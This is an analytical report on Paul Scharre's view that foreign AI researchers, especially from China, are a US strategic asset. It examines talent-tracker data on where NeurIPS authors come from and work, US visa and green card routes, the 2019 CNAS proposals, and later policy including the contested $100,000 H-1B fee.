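# Paul Scharre on AI talent and immigration as a US national security asset

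## Why does Scharre count talent as a source of national power?

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and war. He led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he headed the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to TIME, he left the Pentagon in 2013 and has since worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which now lists him as its executive vice president.

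In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) describes AI as the start of a new industrial revolution and argues that four things will decide which countries emerge stronger: data, computing power, talent and institutions. By talent he means the skilled people, above all researchers and engineers, who turn data and computing power into working AI. He thinks the United States leads China in talent because it recruits from around the world, including from China, and that cutting off this flow would be a serious mistake. Scharre told his old university, WashU, that he meant the book as a blueprint for keeping the United States in the lead (*The AI Battlefield*, 2023).

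Scharre sees AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, like electricity and the internal combustion engine. His *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023), describes how those earlier technologies changed the balance of power. In 1790 Europe, China and India had roughly equal shares of world manufacturing. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two. Industrialisation also changed what made a country strong, as coal, steel and oil became military assets. Scharre told a Carnegie Council podcast in 2024 that he wrote the book to find out what the equivalent inputs are for AI. In a 2023 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, though, he called it a hypothesis that AI will change societies as deeply as the industrial technologies did.

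### The four battlegrounds

Scharre arrives at his list of sources of national power by elimination. Machine learning, the method behind current AI, needs data, computing hardware and algorithms. Algorithms are hard to keep from rivals, and in 2023 he judged that Chinese labs were in many cases only a few months behind the leading American ones. A lasting advantage therefore has to come from something that spreads less easily.

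Scharre compares countries' access to data by how many users their companies reach. He noted that Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users worldwide, against 1.2 billion for the Chinese app WeChat. Data is the input where people most often expect China to win, because China has more internet users and its government has few scruples about watching them, but Scharre thinks this is the wrong measure. Hardware, or "compute", means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The American position in hardware depends on control of chipmaking equipment. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together control about 90 percent of the market for this equipment and can refuse to sell it.

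Institutions are the organisations that put a technology to use, from companies to armed forces. Scharre's example is Britain, which had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan before the Second World War but fell behind in carrier aviation because of squabbles inside its military.

Scharre has described the place of talent among the four in two slightly different ways. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, people and institutions are the means of turning technical inputs into useful applications. In the book, talent is itself one of the "raw elements" that a country has to turn into applications. Siddarth (2023) quotes this passage in a review, *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*. If talent is a raw element, a country can collect many excellent researchers and still get little from them, which is close to Scharre's complaint about the Pentagon and its purchasing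 rules.

Scharre said in 2023 that AI researchers were in very short supply, and pay since then is consistent with that. A November 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described nine-figure packages for top researchers and a reported offer from Meta to one Australian that could have been worth over $1 billion across six years. Pay this high is evidence that companies think a few individuals matter enormously. It is weaker evidence of how much a country gains from its thousandth or ten-thousandth researcher, and national immigration policy is mostly about researchers like these.

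Scharre names hardware and talent as the two areas where the United States has a large "asymmetric advantage", an edge that China cannot easily build for itself. Jeremy Neufeld (2024), director of immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, uses the same phrase for America's ability to draw on the world's scientists. He adds that the country is increasingly squandering this advantage.

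### Are these battlegrounds at all?

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book review*, objected to the book's title, arguing that "resources" would describe data, compute, talent and institutions better than "battlegrounds". The economist Daniel Gross, in *Comment on Scharre* (2025), similarly compares the framework to the "resource-based view" in business strategy, which holds that a firm's advantage comes mainly from its internal resources and capabilities. Gross also cautions, from the same literature, that owning the resources is not enough, because a good strategy has to make them work together.

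In the case of data, the reviewer seems to be right that countries have little to fight over. Two countries can hold copies of the same data, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. Data is also hard to reuse for other purposes. Gross points out that it is typically specific to a domain, and Scharre himself says that better data on Chinese faces will not help anyone recognise other faces, let alone train an AI for a fighter aircraft.

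Talent fits the word much better. A researcher who takes a job in California is not working in Beijing that year, and governments can influence that choice. Gross calls education and immigration policy "the weapons in this battleground". The metaphor still has limits, because education enlarges the supply of researchers and researchers decide for themselves where to live. Their knowledge can also cross a border without them, which is why any gain from Chinese researchers raises the question of espionage.

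### The argument and the population comparison

Put together from the book and the interviews, Scharre's reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries that lead in developing and using such technologies gain economic and military power over those that lag.
2. Algorithms spread too fast to give any country a lasting lead, so a lead has to rest on data, hardware, people and institutions.
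3. Data and chips produce nothing useful until skilled people build something with them, and those people are scarce.
4. Exceptional researchers come from all over the world, many are willing to move, and the United States attracts and keeps them better than China does.
5. With homegrown talent alone, the United States cannot match a country with four times its population.

Scharre concludes that openness to foreign researchers is a source of American power that China cannot match, and that shutting them out would be among the biggest mistakes the United States could make.

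The step from AI to military power is the least certain. The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts it because wars often depend on which side is more willing to endure losses, and AI may do little to change that. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues report his view in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on AI and political economy that includes a chapter by Scharre. Lindsay's doubt weakens the first premise's claim about military power but not its claim about economic power.

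Part of Gross's comment supports Scharre's argument. Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War and the United States led by the end, and Gross attributes the reversal to science, talent and industrial capacity that the United States already had and could mobilise. Training a researcher takes many years, so a country that starts looking for talent only when a crisis comes will probably be too late.

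Scharre's fifth premise, from the Council on Foreign Relations interview, is that the United States, with 330 million people, will always be at a disadvantage against China's 1.4 billion if it relies only on its own people. If it can recruit the best of the world's 8 billion, he argued, it has an advantage that China cannot match.

China has about 4.2 times as many people as the United States. If exceptional ability were equally common everywhere and everyone had the same chance to develop it, China would produce about 4.2 exceptional researchers for each American one, however rare such people are. Nearly four-fifths of the world's exceptional people would come from neither country.

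The 8 billion figure is a ceiling, since no country recruits everyone. On Scharre's figures, if the United States recruited nobody from China, it would need about 17 percent of the exceptional people from the rest of the world to match China. If it recruited from China at the same rate as from everywhere else, it would need about 12 percent, because each researcher who moves from China to the United States adds one to the American total and takes one from the Chinese total. This makes Chinese researchers especially important to the argument, apart from how good they are.

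The comparison rests on unstated assumptions. People need schooling to make use of their ability, and schooling is very unequal across the world's 8 billion people. Population also matters less than the comparison suggests. By Scharre's own account, Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 but well over half of its manufacturing. He needs only the weaker claim that population limits homegrown talent once two countries both have enough universities and laboratories to use the talent they have. That seems reasonable for the United States and China.

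Talented people also have to want to come to the United States. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, writes that the American innovation system has an exceptional "capture effect" that draws in high performers. When the interviewer suggested that Beijing might stop its citizens from leaving, or that Chinese researchers might stay away for fear of discrimination, Scharre agreed that the threat was real. Other countries can also recruit abroad. Neufeld (2026), in *Keeping our Promises*, testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, noted that China's new five-year plan, which its legislature adopted in March 2026, includes an immigration system for high-tech talent. The system is still only planned, but if it worked, China could also recruit from the world's 8 billion people.

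The United States also has to let foreign talent in. Neufeld testified about Erdal Arikan, a Turkish scientist who trained at the California Institute of Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wanted to stay, but could not get a green card (US permanent residence). He returned to Turkey and made a breakthrough in coding theory on which the Chinese company Huawei built its 5G technology. Neufeld concludes that the United States would now lead in 5G if Arikan had received a green card, but the story doesn't support so strong a claim. Huawei's use of his work also shows that companies can profit from a researcher's ideas even when the researcher lives in another country.

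### How a foreign researcher gets to stay

Most skilled immigrants come to the United States through its universities, and skilled-worker visas mainly allow people already in the country to stay. The usual route has four stages.

The F-1 student visa is the widest route for foreign talent. It has no cap, and Neufeld's testimony puts the number of new students at 350,000 to 400,000 a year, though new international enrolment fell 17 percent in 2025.

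After finishing their degrees, foreign graduates can work while still on a student visa through Optional Practical Training (OPT). OPT lasts one year, or three for graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), which normally includes AI researchers. About 64 percent of foreign STEM graduates go straight into OPT, which gives them time to find an employer who will sponsor them.

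The employer then enters them for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The cap for private employers is 85,000 a year, including 20,000 places reserved for people with a master's degree or higher from a US institution. In spring 2025 employers submitted more than 358,000 registrations, over four for each place, and a lottery decided among them. About 52 percent of STEM graduates on OPT eventually get an H-1B.

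From 2026 the lottery gives better odds to more senior workers within each occupation, which puts new graduates at a disadvantage. It weighs all occupations equally, so by Neufeld's calculation a mid-career acupuncturist on $68,000 has better odds than a young paediatric surgeon on $260,000. A new $100,000 fee applies to H-1B workers who enter from abroad, but as of March 2026 it did not apply to people switching from a student visa.

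Some researchers can avoid the lottery. Universities and government or nonprofit research institutions can sponsor any number of H-1Bs, and researchers with a record of extraordinary ability can apply for the O-1A, an uncapped visa that goes to about 10,000 people a year. The university exemption has a drawback for Scharre's purposes, because it gives researchers a reason to stay in academic jobs when they might do more elsewhere. Only 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs work in research and development at startups, compared with 16 percent of those born in the United States. Visa rules are an obvious possible cause of that gap, though other factors may explain part of it.

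The last stage is the green card. *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025) reports that the government issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, some 120,000 of them in the three categories that select for skills or jobs. Spouses and children count towards the limit, so fewer than half of the 120,000 go to workers. More than a million approved petitions are waiting. An H-1B normally runs out after six years, but a worker with an approved petition can renew it a year at a time for as long as the wait lasts. A child who turns 21 during the wait loses the right to stay on the parent's visa.

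The wait depends on nationality, because a further cap limits how many green cards can go to the nationals of any one country. This cap is the same for India as for Iceland. In the category for people with advanced degrees, Indians face an expected wait of more than 100 years, so most of them will never get a green card that way. Chinese applicants have the next longest waits. The rules are therefore tightest for the countries that, by Scharre's population argument, are the most valuable to recruit from.

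## How much does US AI rely on researchers from abroad, and do they stay?

Scharre thinks the United States gains enormously from foreign researchers, however badly its visa system treats them. In his 2023 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations he backed this up with three factual claims about China:

- Most of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and they leave it for the United States.
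- Over half of China's top computer science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school.
- Of those who do a doctorate in computer science there, 90 percent stay.

He named no sources for these figures, but they seem to come from two well-known studies, whose numbers they closely match. His claim about doctorates is close to what the data showed, but his other two claims go beyond it.

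### Where top researchers come from

The claim that most top researchers come from China probably goes back to the Global AI Talent Tracker, a 2020 study by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the tracker, later returned to its data in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025). The paper explains that MacroPolo sampled 675 researchers whose papers NeurIPS had accepted in 2019. NeurIPS is perhaps the leading AI conference and accepts about a fifth of submitted papers. For each researcher, MacroPolo looked up where they took their first degree, where they went to graduate school and where they worked at the time.

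The country of a researcher's first degree serves as a rough proxy for country of origin. Fei-Fei Li, the computer vision researcher, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American. People who emigrate from China before university are probably much more common than Americans who take a first degree there, so the method likely undercounts researchers from China.

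In the 2019 sample, 29 percent of authors were of Chinese origin, against 20 percent from the United States and 17 percent from Europe. China was the largest single source but well short of a majority, so "most" was right only if it meant "more than from anywhere else". China's share also depends on who counts as "top". In an earlier analysis of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25 percent of upper-tier work but only about 9 percent of the most elite work.

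Scharre's claim that most of these researchers are of Chinese origin has since become accurate. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang have continued its tracker in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They found that 57 percent of authors at the 2025 conference were of Chinese origin, up from 46 percent in 2022. But most of these researchers now work in China, so his claim that most leave is no longer true. The two claims were not both true in any round of the tracker.

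### What share of a graduating class leaves?

The tracker is also the likely source for the claim about China's top undergraduates. Of the 2019 authors with a first degree from China, 56 percent were studying or working at US institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. The 56 percent fits Scharre's "over half", but MacroPolo measured it among people who had already published at a leading conference, while his claim is about where a class of students goes.

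The share of China-educated NeurIPS authors who are in the United States can differ greatly from the share of graduates who moved there. Suppose that of 1,000 strong computer science graduates in China, 200 go to the United States and 800 stay, and that 6 percent of those who go later publish at NeurIPS, compared with 1 percent of those who stay. A survey of the 20 resulting authors would find 12 of them, or 60 percent, in the United States, although only 20 percent of the graduates had left China.

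Excluding third countries, the 2019 figures of 56 and 37 percent also split about 60 to 40. If those who left were *k* times as likely to become authors as those who stayed, the share of the class that left is 1.5 / (1.5 + *k*).

| How many times likelier leavers were to become authors (*k*) | Share of the class that left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 12 | 11% |

Scharre's "over half" is correct only if *k* is close to 1. The tracker's data can't be used to measure *k*, but it was probably much higher, because American doctoral programmes select students for research ability and train them to publish, while many of those who stay in China take ordinary software jobs.

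Brookings' *How America lost the heart of China's top talent* reports that 11 percent of graduates from Tsinghua University, China's leading institution, went to study in the United States in 2018, and 3 percent in 2021. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain the fall, because the share going to Britain held steady and the number going to Singapore rose. According to the university's 2022 report, only 7 percent of the graduating class went abroad to study.

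These figures cover all subjects, and the 2022 class included people finishing postgraduate degrees, who have less reason to go abroad for another. The share among computer science undergraduates could be several times higher. Still, 11 percent is far below half, and it is compatible with the tracker if graduates who went abroad were about twelve times as likely to become authors as those who stayed. Scharre's description fits an older generation better. When Shi Yigong, a former vice president of Tsinghua, graduated in 1989, more than 70 percent of the class chose to study in the United States.

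The pattern has changed even among successful authors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that about three-fifths of the 2025 authors with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China, so at most about two-fifths went straight to graduate school in any other country.

### Those who come mostly stay

Scharre's 90 percent has better support. It closely matches a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET quotes *Foreign Policy*'s summary of the study, in which 91 percent of Chinese students who completed a doctorate in AI were still in the United States five years after graduation. Scharre said "computer science" instead of AI and left out the five years, but neither change matters much.

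A five-year stay rate available in 2023 describes people who graduated in 2018 at the latest, before most of the recent deterioration in relations between the United States and China. It also covers only people with doctorates, so multiplying it by "over half" would not give a sound estimate of how many of China's best students the United States keeps.

The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. To see whether the pattern had held, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 people were working in late 2025.

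| Where the 100 researchers worked in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| US companies | 41 |
| Professorships at US universities | 40 |
| Doctoral or postdoctoral positions in the United States | 6 |
| Chinese companies or universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

So 87 of the 100 had stayed. More than half of those in US companies worked for one of the seven largest technology firms, such as Google or Nvidia, and three of the 87 had founded startups. Losing 13 in six years is a little over 2 percent a year. With a sample of only 100 people, the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent, but even 79 percent is high. The stay rate is more impressive because departures rose in other fields. Brookings cites a count of more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin who gave up American positions and returned to China in 2021.

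The sample favours people likely to stay, because some were already established in American careers by 2019 and settled professors move less readily than new graduates. A headcount also gives everyone equal weight, but a single departure could matter more than several of the 87 who stayed. The ten who went to China were an unusually strong group. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American startups build on them.

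### Fewer now leave China

A country can keep nearly all the researchers it has and still fall behind if fewer new ones arrive or a rival's numbers grow faster. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States, so their result doesn't cover Chinese students who never came. The later rounds of the tracker are more useful for that. The figures for where all authors worked in 2022 and 2025 come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which reports the Carnegie results.

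| NeurIPS conference | Authors of Chinese origin | Chinese-origin authors working in China | All authors at US institutions | All authors at Chinese institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 34% | 41% |

The exact numbers are uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang put the share for US institutions in 2022 at 42 percent, while the newer study puts it at 46. The 2019 and 2022 rounds used small samples, while Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors in 2025. NeurIPS also misses researchers whose employers keep their best work secret, as several of the leading American labs do, so the table may understate the American share. None of these problems is big enough to explain a move from 37 to 69 percent.

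The Carnegie Endowment suggests two causes: graduates can more easily find good AI jobs in China, and tighter visa rules have made it harder to leave. A study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford points to the strength of Chinese training. According to Hsiao (2026) in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, the study found that China now produces researchers on frontier models who have never trained, worked or published abroad. If so, some of China's best researchers no longer go to the American universities where, in Scharre's account, the United States wins them over.

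Among authors working in the United States, the share with Chinese first degrees rose from 27 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment found a further rise of 4 percentage points by 2025. On these figures, roughly a quarter of Chinese-origin authors worked in the United States in 2025, down from 56 percent in 2019. The first share could rise while the second fell because the number of Chinese-origin researchers grew so fast. As a share of the world's top authors, Chinese-origin researchers in the United States slipped only from about 16 percent to about 14 percent, while everyone else at US institutions, Americans included, fell from about 43 percent to about 20 percent.

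The United States still receives many Chinese researchers relative to the size of the field, and it depends on them more than it did when Scharre wrote. But it no longer attracts most of the researchers China produces. This weakens his claim that China cannot compete, but makes his warning against cutting off the flow more urgent.

Myers, in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, cites figures that seem to contradict all this. In a 2025 study of 4,622 researchers, 72 percent of those educated in China work in the United States and only 11 percent work in China. The footnotes lead to an unsigned web page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which bears MacroPolo's name and is labeled version 3.0.

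The page is not a reliable source. MacroPolo announced when it shut down that no new work would appear on its site, and the real third round is Carnegie's. The page lists 16 percent of China-educated researchers as having stayed in China in 2019, but the figure in the original tracker was 37 percent. It also credits the 4,622 people, apart from some in industry, with writing 9,087 papers at three conferences. NeurIPS alone had more than five times as many authors in 2025, on fewer papers. And if 38 percent of top researchers were educated in China and 11 percent of those stayed, as listed on the page, homegrown researchers in China would make up only about 4 percent of the world total. In the Carnegie data, they make up nearly 40 percent.

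### How much American labs depend on foreigners

Only 31 percent of the authors at US institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree in the United States. The Carnegie figures for 2025 imply that roughly two-thirds of authors working in the country had taken theirs abroad. Thirteen percent of all authors had a US first degree and 89 percent of those worked in the United States, so they made up about 12 percent of all authors, while 34 percent of all authors worked in the country. Myers cites a figure from the White House Council of Economic Advisers that international students earned nearly 60 percent of the AI-related doctorates at American universities over the past decade.

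Meta's Superintelligence Labs is the usual example of a single company's reliance on researchers from abroad. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the group in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. A leaked list of the lab's original members showed that half came from China, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Ma's *Washington Post* article.

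Meta hand-picked this team and paid extraordinary sums for it, so it may not be typical. According to the summary by 凤凰网, *The Economist* also counted the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that only 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese university. This figure leaves out Chinese-born people who studied entirely in the United States, so the gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks. Still, a lab can evidently build a frontier model with a much lower Chinese share than Meta's.

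These counts also don't measure what a lab would lose without its foreign staff. If Meta had been unable to hire these immigrants, it would have hired other people, presumably ones it considered weaker. How much that matters depends on how much better the very best researchers are than the next best.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

China is also trying to recruit abroad. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, all within the past two years. The results so far look poor. In the Carnegie figures, Chinese-origin researchers who stayed at home make up about 39 percent of all authors, and everyone working in China makes up about 41 percent. Allowing for rounding, this suggests that between 2 and 5 percent of top authors in China took their first degree elsewhere, compared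 with two-thirds in the United States. In the Carnegie sample of just over 10,000 people, the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers and China lost a net 1,729.

Most news reports in October 2026 led with a more striking number. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States, only one made the reverse move to China. This does not mean that 30 people leave China for each one who moves there from the United States, though many readers will take it that way.

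In 2025, 30 authors with Chinese first degrees were working in the United States for every one author with an American first degree working in China. This ratio reflects where people were working at one moment, not how many moved in a given year. It also leaves out Chinese researchers who went home. Yang Zhilin moved from the United States to China and founded one of its leading AI companies, but the ratio excludes someone with his career because they count as a Chinese-origin researcher in China. Researchers from third countries are excluded too, so the ratio is a poor measure of China's recruitment of foreigners in general.

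Part of the imbalance comes from the size of the two groups. Chinese-origin authors outnumber American ones by more than four to one, so the ratio would be above 4 to 1 even if both were equally likely to work in the other country. After adjusting for group size, a Chinese-origin author is still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American one is to work in China, which supports Scharre's view that the United States attracts talent in a way that China does not.

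The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, and its fall to 30 to 1 may be noise rather than a trend in China's favour. In a sample as small as the 2019 one, which had about 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions, a ratio of 46 to 1 would depend on two or three Americans in China, and one more or fewer would change it drastically.

All of these figures also lag behind events, because most people who published at NeurIPS in 2025 decided where to study or work several years earlier. Experts cited by IANS warn that the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not be visible yet. China's visa and grants are also too new to have brought many of the 2025 authors to Beijing or Shanghai.

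## Which immigration changes has he proposed, and what has US policy done?

The most detailed immigration proposals with Scharre's name on them are older than his book. They come from *The American AI Century*, a report he wrote with five co-authors, which CNAS published in December 2019. It makes 25 recommendations on subjects from research funding to chip exports. According to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), Scharre introduced the report at an event the next month and gave Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen particular credit for the detail of the recommendations. Lamberth explained the ones on visas, so others probably worked out the specifics of the immigration proposals.

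### The 2019 blueprint

The report argues for immigration partly because employers can recruit foreigners now, while training a new cohort of American scientists and engineers would take a generation. It recommends that the government support both immigration and domestic training. For schools, it recommends that Congress provide the $4 billion once requested for the Computer Science for All programme and pay for new AI curricula. It also calls for more money for AI research at universities, because federal grants to academia had fallen from $45.5 billion in 2011 to $40.9 billion in 2017 and professors were leaving for companies.

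The report recommends that Congress raise the H-1B cap of 85,000 visas a year and remove it for people with advanced degrees. It also recommends simplifying the application and setting aside a share of visas for startups and small technology firms, for which the paperwork is a heavier burden than it is for Amazon or Google.

Removing the H-1B cap for advanced degrees would exempt most AI researchers from the lottery, since most of them have at least a master's. But it would also exempt people with a master's in any other subject, and some universities might start selling degrees mainly as a way to avoid the lottery. The change also wouldn't create any green cards, so a larger H-1B programme would lengthen the queue for permanent residence.

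Raising the general H-1B cap is an even less targeted way to recruit AI researchers. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* collects estimates of the American AI workforce, which range from about 90,000 to 285,000 people depending on who counts as an AI worker. One year's H-1B visas would nearly equal the low estimate, so most of them must go to people who do other work.

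Before sponsoring a worker for a green card, an employer normally has to show the Labor Department that it can't find a qualified American. Occupations on the department's Schedule A list are exempt. In a more targeted proposal, the report recommends adding "high-skilled AI technologists" to the list, which the department could do without Congress. This would save employers time and money, but Indian researchers would still face the same green card queue. The department would also have to define an AI technologist, and its definition could include ordinary programmers or exclude people who build AI systems under the title of software engineer.

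The most ambitious proposal is a new route for graduate students in AI, which would work as follows:

1. A student wins a place on a pre-approved AI-related graduate programme, passes vetting by the FBI and the State Department, and commits to at least ten years of AI work in the United States after graduation. In return the student gets an "F-prime" visa, which, unlike an ordinary student visa, allows its holder to plan openly on staying.
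2. On graduating, the student receives a conditional ten-year green card in the EB-1 category, normally for people of extraordinary ability. The holder needs no sponsor and can work for any American employer.
3. After nine years of work the holder can apply to have the conditions lifted or to become a citizen, and gets permanent status on completing the tenth.

Congress would have to create this route, which would replace OPT, the H-1B and most of the wait for a green card. The authors contrast it with the idea, popularised by the columnist Thomas Friedman, of "stapling" a green card to every foreign graduate's diploma. They would limit theirs to AI and ask for a commitment in return.

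Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of these people already stay, so the commitment would probably achieve little. The Institute for Progress cites a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates in which one-third of those who had left the country called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. If about a tenth leave, and better visas would have kept a third of those, the commitment would keep only three or four more people in every hundred. But the survey could not cover people who never came, and they may matter more.

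A better reason to adopt the scheme is that it would let workers change employers. Neufeld describes workers waiting for green cards as "professionally immobilized", avoiding risks when they could be contributing most. A new graduate with an open-market green card could start a company straight away.

The proposal's drawbacks are mostly in its details. EB-1 green cards count towards the annual limit and the per-country cap, so unless Congress exempted the new ones, Chinese and Indian graduates might find none available. A student who began a five-year doctorate at 22 would be 37 before their status was secure. Throughout that time, officials would have to decide what counts as AI work. A machine learning researcher who moved into biology could lose the right to stay, even if the move was good for American science.

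### Would more H-1B workers hurt Americans?

Critics of the H-1B say companies use it to hire cheaper workers, whatever Congress intended. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), the proclamation that introduced the $100,000 fee, accuses employers of replacing Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor" and holding down wages. NAFSA, an association for international education, notes that the proclamation singles out IT outsourcing firms and also alleges harm to new American graduates and to national security. Critics also object to the lottery, which until 2026 gave an outstanding researcher the same chance as a routine programmer with the same level of degree.

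*The American AI Century* argues that protection is unnecessary in AI and computer science because employers want far more people than the United States produces. This is the weakest part of its argument. The authors concede that the shortage of AI specialists is hard to quantify, and their firmest numbers come from other fields, such as 300,000 unfilled jobs in cybersecurity. An unfilled job can also mean that the employer offers too little pay.

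Scharre's argument is about exceptional researchers, so it would hold even if ordinary programming jobs had plenty of American applicants. But it supports admitting a fairly small number of such researchers, and a bigger H-1B programme would mostly admit other workers.

The ten-year scheme also addresses the complaint about wages better than a higher cap does. An H-1B worker waiting for a green card depends heavily on one employer, which makes it easier for that employer to underpay them. A worker who can move to a rival at any time is much harder to underpay, and so is less likely to lower the wages of Americans in the same job.

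Another reply is to keep the programme at its present size but select workers by wage. The administration has partly done this with the new lottery weighting, and in the proclamation it told agencies to write rules favouring highly paid workers.

Ranking applicants by salary across all occupations would greatly help AI companies, since few other employers pay as much. The present weighting compares salaries only within each occupation, so AI researchers get no advantage from being in a highly paid field. A rich lab can probably still improve a new graduate's odds by offering far more than the usual rate for the job. That is harder for a startup that pays partly in shares, whereas the 2019 report proposed helping small firms by reserving visas for them. Startups matter here because 28 of the 43 top American AI companies have at least one immigrant founder, according to a count cited by the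 Economic Innovation Group. That figure doesn't show how many founders needed an H-1B, since some may have arrived as children or on other visas.

The pressure in Congress is now to shrink the H-1B programme. Business Standard's *H-1B visa cap* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nick LaLota, a Republican congressman, wanted a bipartisan immigration deal that would lower the cap and expand the H-2 visas that farms and seasonal businesses use. The cap is still 85,000, as it was when Scharre and his co-authors asked Congress to raise it.

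### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

The federal government came closest to the 2019 proposals in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* explains that the order directed agencies to modernise the H-1B rules, set up a programme to attract AI talent from abroad and update their guidance on visas and green cards for people of extraordinary ability. It also directed the Labor Department to seek public input on Schedule A.

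A president can't raise the H-1B cap or create a new kind of green card, so the order could not carry out the larger proposals. The Labor Department could have updated Schedule A on its own, but the order led only to a request for information. In March 2025 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the department update the list.

By then President Trump had repealed Biden's order. The repeal ended the White House's instruction to recruit AI talent abroad, but it did not by itself cancel regulations that agencies had already completed. Trump's replacement order didn't mention loosening immigration rules, according to PYMNTS's summary of an article by Judy Wang and Nicole Turner Lee of Brookings. Trump had earlier promised automatic green cards to foreign graduates of American universities, which would have gone well beyond the 2019 report's scheme for AI students.

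Scharre co-signed three sets of advice to the new administration in early 2025, and immigration appears in only one of them. CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), published on 20 January, recommends faster permits for data centres and power plants, research to make AI more reliable, tighter security and closer monitoring of the most advanced models. It contains no immigration proposal and mentions "specialized talent" only as one of the costs a country can avoid by stealing a finished model.

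In a February TIME article, *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) made five recommendations, none about immigration. They covered computing power and energy, security standards, deals with other countries, the future of the government's AI Safety Institute, and keeping advanced AI out of adversaries' hands.

The exception came in March, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, advised it to "attract top AI talent from around the world". The recommendation is second on their list of ways to promote America's advantage, after building AI infrastructure. In their summary, they don't mention specific visas or repeat the proposals of 2019. Scharre is one of eight authors, listed alphabetically, so the recommendation can't be credited to him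 in particular. They say their submission draws on the January paper, but that paper didn't include this recommendation.

The administration didn't take the advice. The Action Plan came out in July 2025. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, is titled *2025 AI Action Plan* and lists worker retraining, infrastructure, chip manufacturing and research among the plan's contents, but doesn't mention visas. Lawfare described the administration as seemingly indifferent to how its immigration measures would affect the supply of AI talent.

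### The $100,000 fee

Two months after the Action Plan, Trump imposed the $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for one year. Most foreign graduates of American universities could avoid it because it generally did not apply to people who changed immigration status inside the country, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. Littler, another law firm, says employers often misunderstood the policy and that it deterred many of them from sponsoring foreign workers. If so, some employers may have turned away graduates they could have sponsored without paying the fee.

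On 8 June 2026 a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The fee came back within days. University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026) reports that a temporary pause of the ruling let the government keep charging it while an appeals court considered the matter. On 24 July that court refused to suspend the ruling any longer, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026), so the government had to stop. But another district court has found that the president did have the authority to impose the fee, and an appeal against that decision is before the D.C. Circuit.

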